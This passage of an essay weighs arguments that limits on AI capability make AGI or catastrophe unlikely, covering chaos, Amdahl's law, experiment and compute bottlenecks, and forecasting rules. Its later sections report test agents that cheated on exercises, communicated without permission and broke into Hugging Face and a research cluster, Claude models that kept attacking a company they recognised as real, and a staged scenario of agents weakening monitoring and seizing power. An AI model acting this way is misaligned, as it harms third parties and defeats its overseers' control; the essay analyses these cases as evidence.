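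Even the chaotic part would be manageable if someone could adjust the ball's path. Suppose a machine watched the ball and corrected its path after every bounce to within 0.1 mm. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the next correction would reduce it to 0.1 mm again. The ball could stay between the disks indefinitely, although the machine would never predict more than one bounce ahead and its measurements would be a million times coarser than an atom. Some unstable systems can be stabilized without any measurements. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it will stay upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

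Control, though, requires frequent information about the system, a fast response and enough power over it. A machine beside a pinball table could have all of these, but someone trying to steer an economy sees the effects late and has to deal with others who are trying to steer it too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do each day.

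Repeated intervention also has the drawbacks that titotal attributes to experiments. It takes time, some interventions will be mistakes, and people may notice. Chaos is therefore a good argument against one kind of story that AI Impacts criticises, in which an AI takes over by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice and starts a long chain of events. It is a much weaker argument against a takeover by an AI that watches what happens and changes its plan, as people do in any long project.

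### Whether minds are too complex to model

The most ambitious argument of this kind holds that complexity makes AGI itself impossible. It comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reason roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would need to be at least as intelligent as a human.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
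3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system are one.

They conclude that AGI is impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is, and they say the same of machines with the general intelligence of a crow. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

They use "complex system" in a specific sense, for which a review by the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features. The system gains and loses parts over time, its parts interact in ways that depend on their kind, and the boundary between it and its surroundings keeps shifting. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. All four fundamental forces act in it at once, averaging over its possible states doesn't predict its path, and it is chaotic.

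In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, accepts for the sake of argument that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system. But Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that no mathematics ever could. Turing proved a claim of that strength for the halting problem, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for complex systems. They rely partly on the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

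He also disputes the second premise. An emulation copies how a system works in detail, while a simulation in his sense only has to produce the same results. AGI needs to produce results within the wide range of human intelligence, so he thinks an imperfect model could be enough. People drive cars, hold conversations and respond to emergencies with incomplete knowledge, and they sometimes fail. A self-driving car could be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even though nobody could prove that it would never crash.

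Simon points out that predicting exactly where a particular hurricane will reach land is much harder than simulating a realistic hurricane. Copying one person's mind, as people who hope for digital immortality want to do, is like predicting where the hurricane will reach land. Building an AGI is more like simulating a realistic hurricane, because the AGI doesn't have to match any particular person.

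Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an AGI would have to cope with complex systems such as weather and markets, and that no model of these systems is good enough. Simon replies that if people cope with hurricanes, they do so with flawed models, so flawed models are enough. If people don't cope, an AGI can be as intelligent as a human without coping either. This reply seems decisive, because Landgrebe and Smith's argument would otherwise rule out human intelligence as well.

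The same objection is weaker against the argument about emulation. When Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* covered the book, a reader asked whether the reasoning would make human thought impossible too. Others answered that it need not, and one commented that brains can be purely physical even if no computer of reasonable size can model them. This position is coherent, and neither Rapaport nor Simon disproves it. But it only rules out reaching AGI by copying the brain, so the argument against AGI still depends on the premise that there is no other way to build it.

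Language models have since given reason to doubt that premise. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say it is impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to give replies that suit any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies, although he didn't think it understood them. ChatGPT's developers had not modelled any speaker's brain, and it could hold conversations without predicting what a particular person would say.

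### How much regularity is left

Even if AGI is possible, chaos might leave it little room to outperform people. AI Impacts compares three games. Most adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence can't beat them. Chess can be played much better than the best humans play it, as computers have shown since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a better player has to react faster or avoid the chaos.

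A reassuring argument would have to show that most of what matters resembles noughts and crosses or the chaotic part of pinball, and that people have already found nearly all the useful patterns in the rest. Nobody has shown this. The argument would also have to allow for the discoveries that human scientists will presumably keep making. The faster GW calculations and AlphaFold both exploited regularities that earlier methods had missed. However, people remember these cases because they worked, and successes don't show how many other problems have no such regularity.

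The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. As AI Impacts describes it, their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might have little advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers.

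Another possible explanation for the Swedish data is that chief executives also need charisma, and companies that look for both accept somewhat less intelligence. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have found a reason to expect a superintelligence to have a smaller advantage, but not one close to zero. People are bad at many things that chaos doesn't make unpredictable, and even in chaotic systems a more intelligent player may find better rules of thumb.

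## Experiments and other slow steps in engineering

Finding new regularities in the world usually takes trial and error, and trials take time. Premise 4 therefore includes a claim about speed as well as one about calculation. Proponents of the speed claim say that the slowest necessary step limits the pace of progress, so machines that think much faster than people would not get results much faster.

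The computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer that shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a share p of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. By what people now call Amdahl's law, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

If thinking takes up 80% of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.8% of its original time (20% for the other work and 0.8% for thinking). The project is then about 4.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times as fast.

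| Thinking's share of the time | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar argument about AI as a whole, that its hardest problems limit how much it can transform the economy.

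The law is simple arithmetic, so any dispute must be about its inputs. The limit depends heavily on the share of research time spent thinking, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The law also assumes that the other steps take as long as before. If fast thinkers found a way to halve the waiting in the 80% example, the project would run 9.3 times faster instead of 4.8. Even a speed-up of 4.8 times is large, since it turns a ten-year project into one of about two years.

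### Three accounts of the slow steps

In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has working nanotechnology a few days later. He says the scenario rests on "thinkism", the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that science also needs experiments, which take time. Biologists studying how cells age have to wait for cells to age, and physicists have to build a collider before they can use it. A simulated cell can run quickly, but someone still has to check it against real cells, which live at their usual pace. Kelly gives no date by which these delays would end. He expects a superhuman AI to speed up science considerably without making instant discoveries, even in its first year.

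That is a good reply to a scenario measured in days. But Kelly goes too far when he says that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Nobody has drawn every conclusion from the large amount of data that past experiments produced. AlphaFold's success with protein folding, one of the steps in the scenario he mocks, came from such data.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats the same problem as one in economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it would help with a particular task. He lists five things that can limit those returns:

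- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and people
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity and chaos
- human constraints such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around all of them except the laws of physics. He guesses that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

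Even if thinking became 100 times faster, Amdahl's law would allow that tenfold speed-up only if everything else now takes up no more than about 9% of the time. In biology the share seems larger, since cell cultures can take days or weeks and animal experiments months. Amodei's case depends instead on doing more work at once. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of biology's progress. He thinks many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, and that many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that they lacked an idea more than an experiment. However, hindsight makes the idea look easier than it was, because we now know which of many odd facts about bacteria was worth pursuing.

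Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though the first is at least as fast on average. He reasons that some chains of experiments take several years however clever the experimenters are, because each experiment depends on the last. Those chains set a minimum time, but many can run in parallel.

He is also optimistic about clinical trials, because he thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with a third of the effect needs about nine times as many patients. Vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in about nine months. Faster thinking would have saved little time in that case, because Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome becoming public.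 Almost all the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing, which companies and governments shortened by overlapping the steps and paying for doses before the trials had finished.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put most of the slow steps outside the laboratory. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which factories could use well only after they had reorganised around it. In slides for a talk, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the path from research to social effects into four stages and gives the limits on speed at each:

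| Stage | What slows it down |
|---|---|
| New methods | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | A capable model may still be too unreliable to use |
| Early adoption | People need time to learn, and some uses raise safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Arvind Narayanan expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades. He cites an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *Prospect* reports two other examples from him and Sayash Kapoor: hospital systems for predicting sepsis that often failed in use, and self-driving cars that kept meeting unusual situations on the road. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra points to two delays for self-driving cars. Developers have to wait for failures before they can learn from them, and people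 may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that a disappointing model should therefore not make anyone more sympathetic to their view. Their argument supports premise 4 but not premises 2 and 3. They also write that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", external to AI systems, so part of their thesis is a recommendation. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies.

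The three accounts also differ in who is subject to the limits. The time cells take to grow limits everyone, including people who ignore the law, but approval procedures and safety reviews slow down only those who follow them. Amodei acknowledges this when he says that human constraints would hold back an AI that shares our values, and that considering an AI without those values means discussing risk again.

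### Fast minds and people with computers

The need for experiments would be more reassuring if people could already think as fast as they need to. In the exchange Deep Dish quotes, Vaden, a host of the podcast Increments, argues that they can. He says that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon. His example is the unanswered question of why we sleep. A scientist with a computer and an AGI could both test theories in simulation, but they would then have to recruit volunteers, build apparatus and wait for the results. Vaden concludes that the invention of the computer was the big jump and that the step from there to AGI is small by comparison.

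His co-host Ben Chugg agrees that experiments will always take the most time, but denies that this makes the two equal. People hand calculations to computers but still do most of their creative thinking in their own heads, at what he calls "the speed of meat". He asks Vaden to imagine a copy of the Earth where everyone has an enormously faster silicon brain. Vaden agrees that the two societies would quickly diverge.

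Suppose calculation takes up 20% of a project's time, human thinking 60% and experiments 20% (the figures are invented). By Amdahl's law, a computer that makes the calculation practically instant speeds the project up by a factor of 1.25. An AGI that also does the thinking 100 times faster speeds it up by a factor of about 4.9. Both have to wait for the same experiments, but the AGI finishes the project almost four times as fast as a person with the computer. Vaden would be right only if human thinking took up very little of the time.

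Deep Dish sided with Chugg (see the first section). The reason comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise them. Much of that work happens before any experiment, because people can reject a theory that contradicts itself or a published result. The blogger still thinks that nothing an AGI knew would be beyond human understanding, but now regards speed as a big advantage in itself.

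This doesn't show how long the thinking would stay useful. After a while, the surviving theories might all fit the existing evidence, and only an experiment could distinguish them. The AGI would reach that point much sooner than a person would, perhaps with a better experiment in mind.

### What happened when programming became faster

Software offers some of the best evidence, because AI has made one step much faster and companies keep records of the others. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before adding it to the shared code.

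When many changes pass through the same steps, the slowest step limits how many are finished. Suppose programmers write 10 changes a day and reviewers can check 12. If the programmers double their speed, output rises only from 10 to 12, and eight unchecked changes pile up every day. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) links this limit to Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints. It cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. In that data, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer and the teams completed only 21% more tasks.

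*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes a rise of about 46% to AI, after comparing each developer before and after they started using it and adjusting for company-wide changes. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

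The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

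The company began requiring less human review, so review did not hold output at its old level. Whether that was a real saving depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in quick repairs after AI-written changes, but they warn that these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that using AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in collections of code started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

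Some companies go further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid humans to review the code. Others insist that a person must stay accountable for every change. The dispute is over whether review is a delay to remove or a safeguard worth waiting for, and counting merged changes can't settle that.

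According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This is a rough calculation, since more activity isn't the same as more speed and 180% is the top of a range. But the gap is large, and the figure for downloads suggests that demand for new software is a further bottleneck, which faster programming can't remove.

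### Computing power in AI research

A bottleneck could matter more in AI research than in ordinary software. If AI systems learned to improve the algorithms behind AI, the improved systems could do the next round of research faster, and progress might accelerate without any new chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines what he calls one of the strongest objections to this. Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, which takes a lot of computing power, so once all the chips are busy, extra researchers may add very little, however fast they think.

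Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which research speed depends on both computing power C and research labour L:

speed = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C and L both equal 1 today, α is the weight on computing power, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. When ρ is −1, this is Amdahl's law again, with α as the share of the work that does not speed up. As ρ falls further below zero, the formula comes closer to a rule on which the scarcer ingredient alone sets the speed. With computing power fixed and α at 0.5, the results are:

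| ρ | Research speed with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| Close to 0 | 10 | No limit |

Much of the debate therefore depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which is very hard to measure. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025, using two versions of a model and the same data from four AI companies. Labour could easily replace computing power in the first version, but not in the second, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

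In one thought experiment, a company has the same chips as OpenAI, but its researchers are less talented and think ten times more slowly. If computing power were all that mattered, this company would progress nearly as fast as OpenAI, which seems hard to believe. The reply is that the slow researchers would have more chips than they could use, while real researchers already complain that they have too few. Slower thinking could therefore set a company back a lot even if faster thinking helped it much less. But even some people who take the limits of computing power seriously doubt that they would have much effect until research was running about ten times faster.

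Interviews with AI researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* help explain the disagreement. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, so faster programmers would help a lot. Large experiments depend more on computing power. Some researchers expected large gains from better design and fewer hidden bugs, while others expected small gains. They were also unsure how far many small experiments could replace a large one, because some algorithms that work at large scale fail at small scale.

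A speed limit of this kind would still allow considerable progress. At 3.3 times the present speed, ten years of improvement in algorithms would take about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for rejecting the idea that self-improvement leads to superintelligence. They argue that no improvement in an AI's design removes the external obstacles to building and deploying it, including the supply of chips and power. But if software improves quickly enough, an AI company could get much more capable systems out of the chips it already has.

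### Getting around a slow step

Faster thinking can't make a cell divide sooner, but it can reduce the number of times an engineer has to wait for one to divide. Suppose a machine has one of 1,024 possible faults and each test takes a day. An engineer who checks one fault at a time will need about 512 days on average. If each test rules out half of the remaining faults, the search takes ten days. No series of yes-or-no tests can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten, because each test gives at most one bit of information. But the engineer could number the faults in binary and run all ten tests at once, each checking every fault with a 1 in a given position. The search would then take one day, even though each test is as slow as before.

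Tests in real research are rarely so tidy. The experiments also have to be independent enough to run at the same time, and someone has to pay for the equipment. Parallel work doesn't shorten a long study of ageing, because observing more people for one year can't replace following the same person for thirty years.

Automated laboratories choose experiments better and spend less time idle. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days, with software choosing each batch based on earlier results. It found mixtures of catalysts that were six times as active as the ones it started with. The robot saved time by working through the night and by not trying every combination, but the chemical reactions ran no faster. The researchers had built the laboratory and chosen the ingredients, so the robot's success doesn't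 show that one could manage a research programme without that preparation.

Simulation can replace some experiments too. A reader of Kelly's essay argues that once a model captures enough of reality, thinking consists of experimenting on the model. This works where the model is accurate, as it often is for the flow of air over a wing. Where it isn't, someone has to check it against the world, as Kelly says, and titotal's examples show that this can be much more than a formality. But many later projects can use a checked model without waiting for it to be checked again. Amodei hopes that better models of cells and animals will reduce the number of rounds that clinical trials need.

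Some goals require no new physical technology. Proving a theorem, writing software, finding flaws in other people's software and persuading someone over the telephone can all be done without a laboratory. An AI working towards such a goal would still have to wait for computations to finish and people to reply, but it could have thousands of conversations at once.

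## Whether a limit on capability is a limit on danger

Even if language models fall short of AGI however developers train them, sceptics need two more premises to conclude that there is little to fear. Premise 3 is that no other method will produce AGI soon, and premise 5 is that a catastrophe would require more capability than limited systems have. People who agree about language models can still disagree about both premises.

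### The wait for another method

By Lindy's Law, which Scott Alexander applied on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the chance of another big advance within t years is t/(a + t) if the last comparable one came a years ago. The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one such advance and the next. If the next one comes within three years, the whole gap will be at most 12 years long, and the nine years since the transformer will be at least three quarters of it. The assumption makes the chance of that one in four. The table extends the estimate to more precedents and longer waits:

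| Missing advance as big as | a | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

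Alexander uses the two middle rows. He notes that LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models, and that Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. The last column supports his argument less, because it leaves a 10% chance that an advance on the scale of the transformer takes more than 81 years.

The rule would have done badly in the past. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another advance that size by 2026, but Alexander's own list contains none for that period. In 2009, it would have given modern deep learning only about a 2% chance of arriving the next year. Two misses don't refute a rule about probabilities, but they show that it leaves out how many people are working on a problem and whether any of them has a promising idea.

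Another simple rule is to assume that big advances arrive at a constant average rate. Alexander's list has two advances since 1967 that are at least as big as the transformer, counting the transformer itself, or about one every 30 years. The chance of another within three years is then 1 − exp(−3/30), or about 10%. Counting only from 2010 gives one advance in 16 years, and a chance of 17%. Alexander argues that a field's easy discoveries run out, but that it also gains researchers, and that AI has gained them unusually quickly. He therefore thinks Lindy's Law is more likely to overestimate the wait than to underestimate it.

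Alexander's list also contains only advances that led to language models. The next advance might be just as big and still not be the one AGI needs. If only one in three such advances were the right one (an invented figure), his 25% would fall to about 8%, and AGI might need two such advances.

These objections make the date less certain, but they don't make it distant. Even if advances come only once every 30 years on average, the chance of one within 20 years is about 49%. Someone who says that AGI is decades away needs a reason to expect a slower rate.

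A new method might also take years to become useful. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they now have the hardware to scale the next method immediately. That holds only if the next method runs well on today's chips and learns from data that companies already have. If it learned by handling physical objects, developers would first have to collect the data. Alexander also expects laboratories to have several alternatives available when language models stop improving, and to need only a few months to find one that works. The alternatives may exist, but nobody knows whether any of them works at scale.

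Limited models could also bring AGI sooner, because the feedback loop in AI research only requires them to speed up the people working on it. If AI tools doubled the pace of research, researchers would do six years' work in three, and the chance in Alexander's formula would rise from 3/12 (25%) to 6/15 (40%). But a tool that speeds up coding may not help much with the rare insight behind a new method, and the two rejected papers from Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggest that agents are weakest at the part of research that produces such insights. Chollet has complained that language models delay AGI by drawing money and researchers away from other ideas.

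Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, is a thorough sceptic about language models who still expects AGI fairly soon. Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that no known way of improving these models will lead to AGI, that they will become useful tools, and that someone will find a different approach, at a rough guess within 5 to 15 years. Part of the forecast has held up less well than the rest. Ruthenis doubted that longer chains of thought would lead to mathematics "being solved", and warned that the other predictions might fail if they did. Mathematics isn't solved, but OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have brought it closer to being solved than Ruthenis seems to have expected.

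### Capability, defenders and access

Premise 5 is about what harm requires, and much harm doesn't require general intelligence. In 2017 a computer worm called WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. It could do little except copy itself between computers and lock their files. It did so much damage because many hospitals hadn't installed an update that would have stopped it.

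How dangerous an attacker is therefore depends on how its abilities compare with the defender's. Generality can help an attacker, but so can patience, speed and a large number of targets. Repeated attempts help an attacker as they help a model solving a problem. An attacker that succeeds against only one target in 9,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success if it tries 9,000 of them. If every target became ten times harder to enter, the chance would fall to about 10%, even though the attacker's abilities had not changed. Better models can also help defenders, who can use them to find and repair their own weaknesses first. This will be easier in some fields than in others. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in hours, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months even in an emergency.

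How dangerous a model is depends as much on its access as on its ability. A model that can break into company networks is nearly harmless on a computer with no connection to them, and a mediocre one can do a lot of damage if someone has given it the passwords. A proof about what a transformer can compute doesn't determine what a model is connected to or which passwords it has.

### Agents in other people's systems

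In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be solving security exercises, isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission in under a week. About 700 later joined the attack.

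OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. It also says that a team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp its significance.

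The agents did all this to score well on a test. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the exercises the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. Many agents had already found the required answers by cheating. They believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had found the answers, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

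These agents were clearly limited. They misunderstood their own test, kept working on exercises they couldn't solve and sometimes got in one another's way. But they also found security flaws that nobody had known about. Their mistakes may be evidence that they fell short of general intelligence, but Hugging Face still had to clean up after them.

The investigation covered only the period up to 13 July, so it didn't examine the later entry into OpenAI's cluster. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

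After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model entered real systems, at three organisations in all. The models had a fictional target to break into, and their instructions said that they had no internet access. Through a mistake in the setup, they did have it. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

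| Model | What it entered | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the target was real in all four runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's systems, after software it had published online ran on 15 computers | Considered that the internet was real, then concluded that it was a simulation |
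| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic says that the models used basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. The break-ins are therefore evidence of weakness in some defences at least as much as of strength in the models. Anthropic also describes the incidents as closer to a failure in running the tests than to a failure of alignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It has an obvious interest in that reading, but it also reports evidence against it, which is that Opus 4.7 kept going after working out that it was attacking a real company.

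Which reading is right hardly matters for premise 5, because the victims needed protection from what the models did, whatever the models wanted. In OpenAI's case the agents were trying to pass a test, and in Anthropic's they were mostly following instructions in what they took to be a game. Both cases count against the argument in Deep Dish that language models are harmless because they have no desires of their own.

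### Novices in a laboratory

Hacking requires only a computer, so physical harm is a better test of the idea that the world outside the computer limits AI. People worry most about biology, because a capable model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with harmless materials. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. The models' usual safety filters were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete, without instruction, a set of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

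Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but even that difference could have been due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, people using language models rated the models as less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without them had become more confident that the models would have helped.

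The result fits what Kelly and titotal say about the gap between knowing and doing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that language models helped novices much more with biology problems at a computer than they had in the laboratory. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

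But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with a language model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with language models also reached more of the intermediate steps in 21 of 22 comparisons. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none.

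The models are also old. Participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations in November and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice. This matters for premise 4 because it suggests that participants' clumsiness in the lab wasn't the only obstacle, and that better models could remove part of what held them back. Measuring how much would take another trial with current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

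The participants also differ from the people one would worry about. Hong and colleagues gave them a working laboratory and all the materials, which an amateur would have to obtain, so the real task is harder than the trial. But a trained biologist could judge a model's advice far better than a beginner could, so a trial with beginners doesn't measure what a model adds for an expert.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

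The incidents disprove premise 5 only if "catastrophe" includes break-ins, and few people use the word that way. Hugging Face lost some private data, shut the agents out and kept operating. In a catastrophe, nobody can shut the system out, or the damage is too great to repair by the time someone does.

An attacker who will take any target needs only one success in many attempts, but a plan to take control of a company or a country succeeds only if every necessary stage works, so the risk of failure compounds as in LeCun's formula. Four stages with a 50% chance each all succeed about 6% of the time. At 90% each, they all succeed about 66% of the time. The sceptics' points about reliability, slow experiments and chaotic systems are therefore stronger arguments against the risk of takeover than against the risk of lesser harm. They are weaker if a failed stage goes unnoticed and the system can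 try again, so it also matters, as titotal asks, how long an AI can experiment before it runs out of time, makes a mistake it can't undo or gets caught.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the distance is shorter than it looks. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She describes the rest of the way roughly as follows:

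1. Agents set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They draw in newer and more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, which the agents can then use to seize power.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first stage within six months of the attack's investigation, so there should be some evidence for or against her prediction by about February 2027. Her figure of 50% is harder to assess, because nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. The agents had not attempted any of the later stages. They were pursuing a test score and, by Cotra's account, not trying very hard to hide from people. One reader listed seven ways in which an AI might seize power, including superhuman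 nanotechnology, biological threats and a robot coup, and doubted that most of them would be available so soon.

Her account does show that little of the route depends on the abilities the agents start with. In the third and fourth stages, people give the systems access because the systems are useful. Limits on capability protect against this only while they keep people from relying on the systems, and companies already rely on systems that are widely seen as limited. A sceptic can reasonably answer that agents still do badly at long, messy work, such as running a hidden operation for months while people are looking for it.

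An engineered epidemic wouldn't require an AI to carry out a long plan, because people would do the planning and the virus would spread by itself. The danger depends on whether a model provides the step that a small group lacks. Deep Dish is therefore consistent when it warns about biological weapons but doesn't predict that AI will take over.

### Four positions

Since views about language models and views about danger are separate, people hold all four combinations:

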